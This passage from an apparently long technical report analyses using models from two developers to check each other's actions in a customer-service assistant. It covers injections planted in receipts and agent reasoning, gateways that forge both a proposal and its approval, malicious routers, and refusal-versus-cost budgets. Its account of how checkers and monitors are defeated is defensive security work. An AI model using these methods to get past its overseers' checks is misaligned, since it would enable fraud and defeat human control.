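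The choice of model mattered much more for attacks that tried to block correct payments. All 38 notes planted in the agent's written reason made Mistral's model reject at least half of the payments they targeted. Seventeen did so for Alibaba's model, nine for Meta's and none for Google's. When Zanolini hid the written reason from the checkers, the notes had almost no effect. A checker should therefore see an action's details and independent evidence, but not the agent's written reason for it.

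These blocking attacks cause simple voting to reject many correct payments. Across tests with and without attacks, a majority vote blocked 57.1% of correct payments, and the best weighted vote 7.4%. A rule that required approval from readers of at least two different sources blocked only 0.9% and allowed no more fraud than the weighted vote. One attack still defeated the purpose of this rule by leaving only two checkers that would approve, both of which read the invoice. Adding an ordinary program that compared the payment with the accounting record solved that problem, because persuasive text has no effect on such a program.

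Zanolini acknowledges that if all the evidence were in structured records, three such programs could replace the AI checkers. The appliance company should use ordinary software to check whether an order exists and how much the customer paid. It needs a model for questions that such software can't easily answer, such as whether a photograph shows a broken door.

### Following one attack through a checker

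Suppose a man who has bought nothing asks the appliance company for a $300 refund and attaches a fake receipt containing hidden instructions for the assistant. Model A handles the conversation, and model B, from another developer, can veto the refund.

If B reads only the typed message, it lets through what looks like an ordinary refund request. If B also reads the receipt, it may detect the attacker's instructions in it and stop the attack, but those instructions could also defeat B, since some attacks that work on A will work on B too.

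Now suppose A follows the instructions, proposes the refund and drafts a reply saying the money is on its way. If B reads only the draft, the message looks polite and harmless, so the attack passes again. If A has already issued the refund, even a correct veto from B comes too late to stop it.

The attack fails if B must check the refund against the company's records and approve it before any money moves. B receives an amount, an account and an order number, and finds no matching order. The receipt's hidden instructions can't influence B because B never reads the receipt. A simple program could make the same check.

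The same checker would approve a refund for a customer who bought a dishwasher and falsely says it arrived broken. The order exists, the amount is right and nobody has refunded it before, so B would find no discrepancy in the records. Requiring the customer to return the dishwasher would help the company more than adding a third model.

B would also miss an attack that doesn't involve a refund. If the man persuades A to look up another customer's address, B has nothing to review because it checks only refunds. The company would have to make B check lookups too, or have it compare any address in A's reply with the account of the person asking.

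## New points of attack in a multi-developer system

The appliance company's tests of models A and B assume that nothing alters the company's messages to each model or the model's answers. Adding a second developer usually means adding accounts, software and companies that could make this assumption false. Controlling one of these can be enough for an attacker to defeat both models without a jailbreak.

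### What comes with the second developer

Each developer gives the company a key, a secret code that the company's software sends with every request. Anyone who steals a key can use that developer's models at the company's expense, so the company has another key to protect with each developer it adds.

The second developer also receives customers' messages. If each developer independently had a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 2%. Voting sends every message to both developers, so a leak at either one would expose them all. Permanently assigning each customer to one model limits a leak to the customers assigned to that developer's model.

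Developers use different formats for instructions, conversation history and tools, so software has to translate between them, and its mistakes can be hard to notice. For six days in July 2026, two versions of the open-source gateway LiteLLM moved some instructions to a different part of the request when sending coding sessions to Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service. LiteLLM (2026) reports that the answers stayed correct, and that customers could see the fault only in their caching statistics and in bills two to three times as high. A similar fault that dropped the company's safety instructions would be worse because, as Reflection's tests showed, a weak model may depend on them to resist injections.

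Each developer also updates its models on its own schedule, and any update can make the company's test of the pair out of date.

Finally, many companies add a gateway so that they need only one format, one key and one bill. The gateway matters most for security because every message to either model passes through it.

### How a gateway can read and change messages

Security papers often call gateways "routers" or "relays", even when the customer chooses the model. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe what happens to each request:

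1. The company's software opens an encrypted connection to the gateway and sends the request, along with a key that the gateway issued.
2. The encryption ends at the gateway, which now has the request in readable form. It checks the key and selects an account with the right developer.
3. The gateway attaches the developer's own key and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection.
4. The developer's answer comes back over that connection. The gateway decrypts it, records the usage and passes it on to the company.

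The gateway can therefore copy any password or address in a message and change the model's answer. To issue a refund, model A returns a tool call, a structured instruction that the company's software carries out. Whoever controls the gateway can change the amount or the account to be paid, and the company's software has no original to compare it with. Developers could make such changes detectable by signing their models' tool calls. But Crosley (2026) reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that the main academic study of malicious gateways found no major developer doing so.

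This kind of attack bypasses the protection two models are supposed to give. Suppose B must approve every refund that A proposes, and both connections run through one gateway. An attacker who controls the gateway can write both the proposal and the approval. The 4% joint failure rate from the worked example is then irrelevant, because the attacker doesn't need an input that defeats either model.

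A shared gateway can also turn one developer's outage into an outage for everyone, even though companies often install gateways to keep working when one developer's service fails. In September 2026, a LiteLLM customer's gateway kept retrying a developer whose service was failing, while a database that the gateway relied on was also unreachable. Because of a bug, the gateway's records of failed attempts roughly doubled in size with each retry, until the gateway ran out of memory and crashed.

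### Which risks a single-developer system shares

A company that uses models from only one developer may still have a gateway, for example to track spending. The table compares four set-ups, on the assumption that an outside company runs the gateway.

| | One developer, direct | One developer, gateway | Two developers, direct | Two developers, one gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keys to protect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2, in one place |
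| Outside companies that receive messages | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Can a company other than the developer change answers? | No | Yes | No | Yes, from both models |
| Update schedules to follow | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Stolen keys and altered answers are therefore risks of using a gateway, however many developers it connects to. Adding a second developer makes the gateway a more valuable target for attackers, and the shared gateway removes some of the separation that the company hoped to gain by adding that developer. A company that already uses a gateway adds fairly little risk by reaching another developer through it, but it also gains less protection than it would from a direct connection.

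If the company runs the gateway on its own machines, one fewer outside company receives its messages, but the company then has to keep the gateway software secure itself.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the same campaign had compromised on 19 March. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated build system. Dholakia and Jaff, two LiteLLM executives, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the system didn't pin Trivy to a specific version, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing credentials there. They believe the compromised scanner read those credentials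 and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code looked for secrets in environment variables (settings that programs read when they start), keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials and database passwords. The security advisory PYSEC-2026-2, reproduced in full in Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), also lists cryptocurrency wallets and records of typed commands. The advisory adds that the code installed a backdoor, disguised as a telemetry service, which contacted the attackers for further instructions. In version 1.82.7, the code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started on a machine with the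 package installed.

Accounts of how long the two versions were available differ by a factor of more than four.

| Source | Time available | Start of quarantine, UTC |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | – |
| FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 minutes | 11:25 |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | – |
| Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026) | About 3 hours | About 13:38 |

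PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its other numbers fit. The attackers uploaded the first version at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes later. That is 11:58 at the earliest, half an hour after FutureSearch says the quarantine began. Adding 2 hours 32 minutes to the upload time puts the quarantine at 13:11, or 13:24 if PyPI counted from the second upload.

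The download counts also support the longer period. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives 102,293 and 16,846 for the two versions, which add up to the same total. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions. At that rate, 46 minutes would produce only about 78,000 downloads. FutureSearch's count of 46,996 is plausible for the first 46 minutes, but the attack continued after that. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, since one automated system may download a package many times.

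A company checking whether it was affected should use a wider window than any of these. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC to investigate, because PyPI had deleted the malicious versions by then. Even a company that never installed them may have lost credentials through Trivy, the compromised scanner. The security company SOCRadar, quoted in CPO Magazine, found that the earliest stolen records dated from 19 March and that 95% of the affected organisations had already been hit through Trivy.

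LiteLLM tightened its release process afterwards, but attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026. Its own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package of the software) had been safe in March because the image's dependencies were fixed to specific versions, but in October the malicious version also reached the registries that distribute those images.

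Attackers can also steal keys through ordinary bugs in a gateway. Crosley describes a LiteLLM flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any user with a valid gateway key make the gateway send its developers' keys to an address the user chose. *InferD* (2026) shows that attackers are looking for such openings. Its decoy LiteLLM gateway received requests carrying programs written to collect cloud credentials and return them in the gateway's reply. A company that monitors only unexpected outgoing connections would miss that kind of theft.

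### How often gateways misbehave

Some gateways are malicious from the start. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid gateways from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. They sent coding tasks through each and ran the returned tool calls in an isolated environment. One paid gateway and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen gateways used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

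Two of the nine that inserted code hid it well enough that a short test would have missed it. According to Crosley, who read the full paper, one inserted none during the first 50 requests, and the other inserted it only when an agent was working without human approval on projects in certain programming languages.

These gateways were cheap and came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Liu and colleagues did not test established services such as OpenRouter. Finding one malicious gateway among 28 paid ones is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

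A trustworthy gateway may forward requests to an untrustworthy one. Researchers set up poorly secured gateways as decoys, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The decoys exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions, and in 401 of those sessions the agent was running commands without asking for approval. Customers choose only the first gateway in the chain and can't see the rest.

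Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, ran the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode through a gateway that altered the model's answers by inserting harmful actions from a set of 400. Some alterations replaced only the answer, while others also rewrote the model's explanation to match the harmful action. Without extra safeguards, the agents stopped none of these alterations. In tests on Claude Code, a list of permitted actions and a review by a language model both helped, but neither solved the problem.

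The most recent study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), is more reassuring about inserted code. Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 gateways that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They screened 3,332 answers to coding and set-up questions and confirmed no malicious insertions. But if 2% of gateways inserted code, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, a sample of 20 would include no such gateway about two thirds of the time. The researchers also sent the questions without the tools and credentials that trigger some attacks.

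Wu and colleagues did find other problems. In the first round of tests, four gateways returned tool calls even though the request had turned tools off. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) than the developer did for an identical request. These gateways may have added hidden instructions to the request or miscounted, but the team couldn't tell which.

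### Paying for two models and getting one

A gateway can also answer with a different model from the one the customer asked for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models as sold by three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. To check each model's identity, they compared the style of its answers with that of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this check, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through each of the three services.

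Depending on the service and model, answers to harmful requests ranged from less harmful than the official model's to nearly twice as harmful. A deployer who measured jailbreaks through such a service could be measuring the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues excluded services that disclose where they send requests, so their failure rate doesn't apply to gateways like OpenRouter.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, seven of the ten gateways that charged less than the developers gave answers noticeably different from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The different answers could also come from changed settings, added instructions or stored answers, so they don't prove that a gateway substituted another model.

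Substitution could remove most of the protection the appliance company gains from a second model. In the worked example, 100 of 1,000 attacks get past A, but only 40 get past both A and B. If the gateway secretly used A to answer B's requests too, up to 100 attacks would get past both checks. To save money, the gateway's operator might also serve one cheap model under both names, and the pair could then be weaker than A alone.

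### Remedies and their limits

A company that uses models from only two developers can avoid the gateway by connecting to each developer directly, but its own code then has to translate formats and handle outages. The packages that developers supply for these connections can also be compromised. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package on PyPI. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends ordinary web requests to Mistral instead of using the package, and a deployer can do the same.

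The company can keep its gateway for A and connect directly to B. B should review the refund that the company's software is about to issue, after A's answer has passed through the gateway. Someone who controls the gateway could then change A's proposal but not B's verdict. An ordinary program that checks the order records would add a safeguard that doesn't depend on either connection.

Separate keys limit the damage from a theft. Each key should allow only the models and spending its task requires. The keys for A and B should be on different machines, since the March malware took every secret it could find on a machine. The gateway's machine shouldn't hold passwords for the refund system. These measures don't prevent a gateway from reading or altering the messages it handles.

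Companies can protect themselves from malicious updates by recording the exact version and digital fingerprint of every package they install. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM would have allowed the malicious March versions. PyPI also suggests waiting before installing a new release, for example for three days, which would have been long enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks. Checking signatures would not have stopped the October attack, because LiteLLM's own system had signed the malicious version.

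But a company that never updates keeps old flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM said version 1.82.6 was safe to stay on. It later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6, had a flaw in how they checked keys that could let attackers tamper with database queries. Urgent security fixes therefore need a way around the waiting period.

Because the gateway can change the model name attached to an answer, the company can check which model answered by sending the same questions through the gateway and directly to the developer. Wu and colleagues chose questions that the official model answered correctly and several cheaper models got wrong. One comparison isn't enough, because when they retested 35 combinations of gateway and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse. A gateway that recognises the test questions could also send only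 those to the real model.

Special hardware can prevent the gateway's operator from reading or changing messages. Xie and colleagues put the part of a gateway that handles messages inside an enclave, an area of a computer that even its owner can't look into. The customer's software sends nothing until it has verified a cryptographic proof that the enclave is running the expected code. In tests, the system blocked all four types of attack that Liu and colleagues had defined, and added about six milliseconds per request. The code that handles messages is only 851 lines long, which makes it practical to audit.

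Such a gateway passes messages on without changing them, so the company still has to put them into each developer's format itself. The operator can see the length and timing of messages and choose which account handles them. The design also assumes that the developer is honest and that nobody can extract secrets by physically attacking the hardware or measuring its behaviour. If a jailbreak works on the model, the enclave delivers the harmful answer unchanged.

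## Price, delay and wrongly refused requests

Developers charge for every token a model reads or writes, so a system's running cost depends mainly on how many models handle each request. Routing takes one call per request, and an ensemble takes one call per model. Cross-checking adds one call, or two if separate checkers read the request and the answer.

### The price of a million requests

Suppose the appliance company's assistant handles one million requests a month, each with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. By the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*, each request has about 1,500 words of input (instructions, records and conversation) and 375 words of output, including any reasoning.

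The table uses the latest published prices at the start of December 2026. The Haiku, Sonnet and Opus prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, and the Luna price comes from OpenAI's September price list. The Fable price comes from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), the prices of the two GPT-6.2 models from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), and the Argon price from *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026).

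| Models | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $450 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $9,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | $18,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $36,000 |

Using either Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol alone costs the company $9,000 a month, as does splitting requests evenly between them. Requiring both to approve every answer costs $18,000, the same as using Opus 5.5 alone. Adding a Haiku or Luna checker that reads each request and answer (2,500 tokens) and writes 200 tokens costs another $350. Haiku and Luna cost the same, so the company can pick the one from a different developer than the model that answers the request.

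The real bill will differ from these figures. Anthropic charges a tenth of Sonnet's usual input price for text it has recently stored, so if 1,200 of the 2,000 input tokens are instructions repeated in every request, Sonnet's bill falls to about $6,840. Anthropic also negotiates volume discounts, and a company that splits its traffic has less volume to negotiate with.

Bills can differ even when prices per token are equal, because models break text into different numbers of tokens. Willison (2026) found in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that one long prompt used about 1.25 times as many tokens on Haiku 5.5 as on its predecessor. Models also differ in how much they write. Opus 5.5 charges half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but on a coding test that Franzen describes, an average task cost $12.82 with Opus at its maximum effort setting and $6.72 with Fable. Their scores were almost the same.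 The company should therefore run a sample of its own requests through each model and compare the charges.

Prices also change. Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December, as scheduled in its price list. If the company had required Argon and Sonnet to agree on every request, its bill would have risen from $18,000 in November to $27,000 in December. If it had split requests evenly between the two models, it could have moved Argon's half to Sonnet and avoided the increase.

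### Waiting for two models

When the company calls two models at the same time, the customer waits for the slower one. If model A takes three seconds and model B takes five, the wait is five seconds. It rises to eight seconds if the second call needs the first one's answer, because the calls then have to run one after the other.

Two equally fast models are slower together than one alone, even when they run in parallel. Suppose each takes three seconds on 95% of requests and ten seconds on the rest, independently of the other. The average wait is 3.4 seconds for one model, 3.7 for two in parallel and 6.7 for two in series. With either arrangement, the share of customers who wait at least ten seconds rises from 5% to almost 10%.

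A checker that reads only the request can run alongside the main model and may add no delay. A checker that reads the answer has to wait for it, so the company can't show the customer the answer as the model writes it. If the checker reviews only refunds, only customers asking for refunds have to wait.

The effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons, can matter more than the choice of model. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle. At low effort it took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents, and at maximum effort it took over five minutes and cost 3.4 cents. A verdict on a refund should need much less reasoning than that, but 3.4 cents is almost four times what the assistant itself costs per request in this example. For Fable, a more expensive model, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the answer begins after about 232 seconds at maximum effort.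 Adding a faster model to an ensemble with Fable at that setting wouldn't shorten the wait.

A system that needs two models to agree also stops working whenever either service is down. *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* (2026) showed that Argon was available 99.4% of the time through one of Google's services in mid-October and 82.6% through another. If each model were available 99.4% of the time and the two failed independently, both would be available at once 98.8% of the time.

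### A monthly budget that includes mistakes

To compare the arrangements, the company also has to put a price on successful attacks and wrongly refused customers. This budget relies on the following assumptions:

- Of the million requests, 1,000 are attacks, each tried once. Every attacker wants a refund or another customer's address.
- As in the earlier worked example, 10% of attacks get past A, 8% get past B and 4% get past both. These rates are invented and don't describe Sonnet or GPT-6.2 Sol.
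- Each model or checker wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate requests it sees.
- A wrong refusal costs $2 in staff time, and a successful attack costs $300.
- The cheap checker stops a quarter of the attacks that get past B.
- The stronger single model costs twice as much as B and falls to half as many attacks.
- Five percent of requests lead to a refund or an address lookup.

| Arrangement | Model bill | Legitimate requests refused | Attacks that succeed | Total monthly cost |
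|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | $9,000 | 10,000 | 80 | $53,000 |
| Even split between A and B | $9,000 | 10,000 | 90 | $56,000 |
| A and B must both approve everything | $18,000 | 10,000–20,000 | 40 | $50,000–70,000 |
| B with a cheap checker on everything | $9,350 | 10,000–20,000 | 60 | $47,350–67,350 |
| One stronger model | $18,000 | 10,000 | 40 | $50,000 |
| B, with A approving refunds and lookups | $9,450 | 10,000–10,500 | 40 | $41,450–42,450 |

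In every row, wrong refusals cost more than the models do. When either of two models can block a request, together they wrongly refuse 10,000 requests if they always make the same mistakes and 20,000 if their mistakes never overlap. Requiring A's approval for everything stops 40 attacks that would have got past B, but at worst the company turns away 250 legitimate customers for each attack stopped.

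That arrangement is cheaper than B alone only if an average attack costs more than $225, or more than $725 if the models never wrongly refuse the same request. With 100 attacks a month instead of 1,000, both thresholds would be ten times as high. A company that doesn't know how often people attack its assistant should check its logs for attacks before it pays for a second model.

The cheap checker's price hardly matters compared with the cost of its mistakes, which would be up to $20,000 a month if it wrongly refused 1% of requests and at most $2,000 if it wrongly refused 0.1%. The company would have to measure that rate on its own customers' messages, because wrong refusals tend to be concentrated in certain subjects. For example, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's stricter cyber safeguards may interfere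 with some legitimate security testing. The company should also measure the rate on the finished system, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's combined safeguards refused more than tests of each safeguard alone predicted.

The cheapest arrangement uses A to check only the requests that could do damage. A full-strength model then costs $450 a month as a checker, only $100 more than using a cheap one on everything, and A can't wrongly refuse the other 95% of customers. The result partly depends on what attackers want. If half of them only wanted the assistant to write something it shouldn't, A wouldn't check those attacks and 60 would succeed. At $300 each, the total cost would be about $48,000, still less than that of B alone.

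### Keeping two models up to date

Each model in a pair needs its own instructions and tests, and an update to either model means testing the pair again. OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, then GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Sol by mid-November. Companies don't always have to switch to a new version immediately. Anthropic, for instance, says it won't retire Haiku 5.5 before October 2027.

Updates can break a checker for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists five changes that affect software written for Sonnet 5. The model now returns an error, for example, if the software forces it to use a particular tool, which is a common way to get a verdict in a fixed format. Haiku 5.5 returns an error if the software changes the default temperature, as a company might do to get more consistent verdicts. If the company counts an error as approval, such an update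 could disable the check without anyone noticing.

Testing both models by sending each the 1,000 attacks from the worked example five times would cost only about $90, and Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait. Most of the expense is staff time for rewriting instructions, checking grades and investigating failures. If each update takes five days at $600 a day and each model has four updates a year, a second model adds $1,000 a month. The days, daily rate and number of updates are assumptions. This cost doesn't shrink with traffic, so a company with 10,000 requests a month would pay $90 for the second model's answers and $1,000 for its upkeep.

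A second developer also means a second contract, with its own rules on customers' data. According to the product profile *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days to monitor abuse unless it approves an eligible customer's request to keep none. A company that has promised to delete messages within a week would have to get that approval first or change its promise. OpenAI also charges 10% more for regional processing, and Anthropic charges 10% more for processing only in the United States. With both surcharges, the $18,000 pair would cost $19,800. A gateway can reduce the number of bills and formats, but it brings the security risks described earlier.

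### Other uses of the same money

Having A review everything adds $9,000, which would also pay for the upgrade from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5. In the budget, the stronger model matches the pair's best case without a second contract. The company would have to test whether a more expensive model halves successful attacks, but differences of that size are common, as in the 2026 injection contest. Price is a poor guide to these differences, so the company should include cheaper models in the comparison.

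A newer model is sometimes both safer and cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says Opus 5.5 resists prompt injection better than Opus 5 and costs 40% less to run. The price per token fell by 20%, so the rest of the saving must come from using fewer tokens or from a lower price for stored text. A company still on Opus 5 should probably try the upgrade before considering a second developer.

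The appliance company could also spend the money on a dedicated guard model. If it runs an open one itself, it pays for the machine and its maintenance instead of for each request. At its volume, that could easily cost more than the $350 for a Haiku or Luna checker. The company would also need to run the same test for wrong refusals on the guard model.

Tighter limits on what the assistant may do can save more than either. Suppose the company requires staff to approve any refund above $50, and 5,000 legitimate refunds a month exceed that limit. Reviewing them at $2 each costs $10,000. If attackers then take $50 each time, the loss from the 80 attacks that get past B falls from $24,000 to $4,000, so the company saves $10,000 after paying for the reviews. These figures are assumptions too, and a refund limit doesn't protect customers' addresses.

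Such a limit also makes a second model less valuable. Once a successful attack costs only $50, using A to stop 40 of them a month saves $2,000. Having A approve everything costs far more, at $9,000 a month. Having A approve only refunds and lookups would cost about as much as it saves, including upkeep and wrong refusals. The company should therefore set its limits first and then calculate whether a second developer is still worth paying for.

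| Option | When it is the best choice |
|---|---|
| One model, as now | Attacks are too rare or too cheap to justify the upkeep of a second model |
| A stronger single model | It lets through no more attacks than the pair, at a similar total cost |
| An even split | The models are about equally strong, a total failure would be far worse than a partial one, and staff can switch one off quickly |
| Two models that must approve everything | Almost any request could do serious harm, and delays and extra refusals are acceptable |
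| A second model for risky actions only | Few requests can do serious harm, and software can reliably pick them out |
| A cheap checker on everything | Tests show that it stops attacks the main model misses and refuses very few legitimate requests |
| A dedicated guard model | The main danger is a kind of harm that the guard was trained to recognise |
| Tighter limits | Ordinary software can enforce them, and few legitimate customers run into them |
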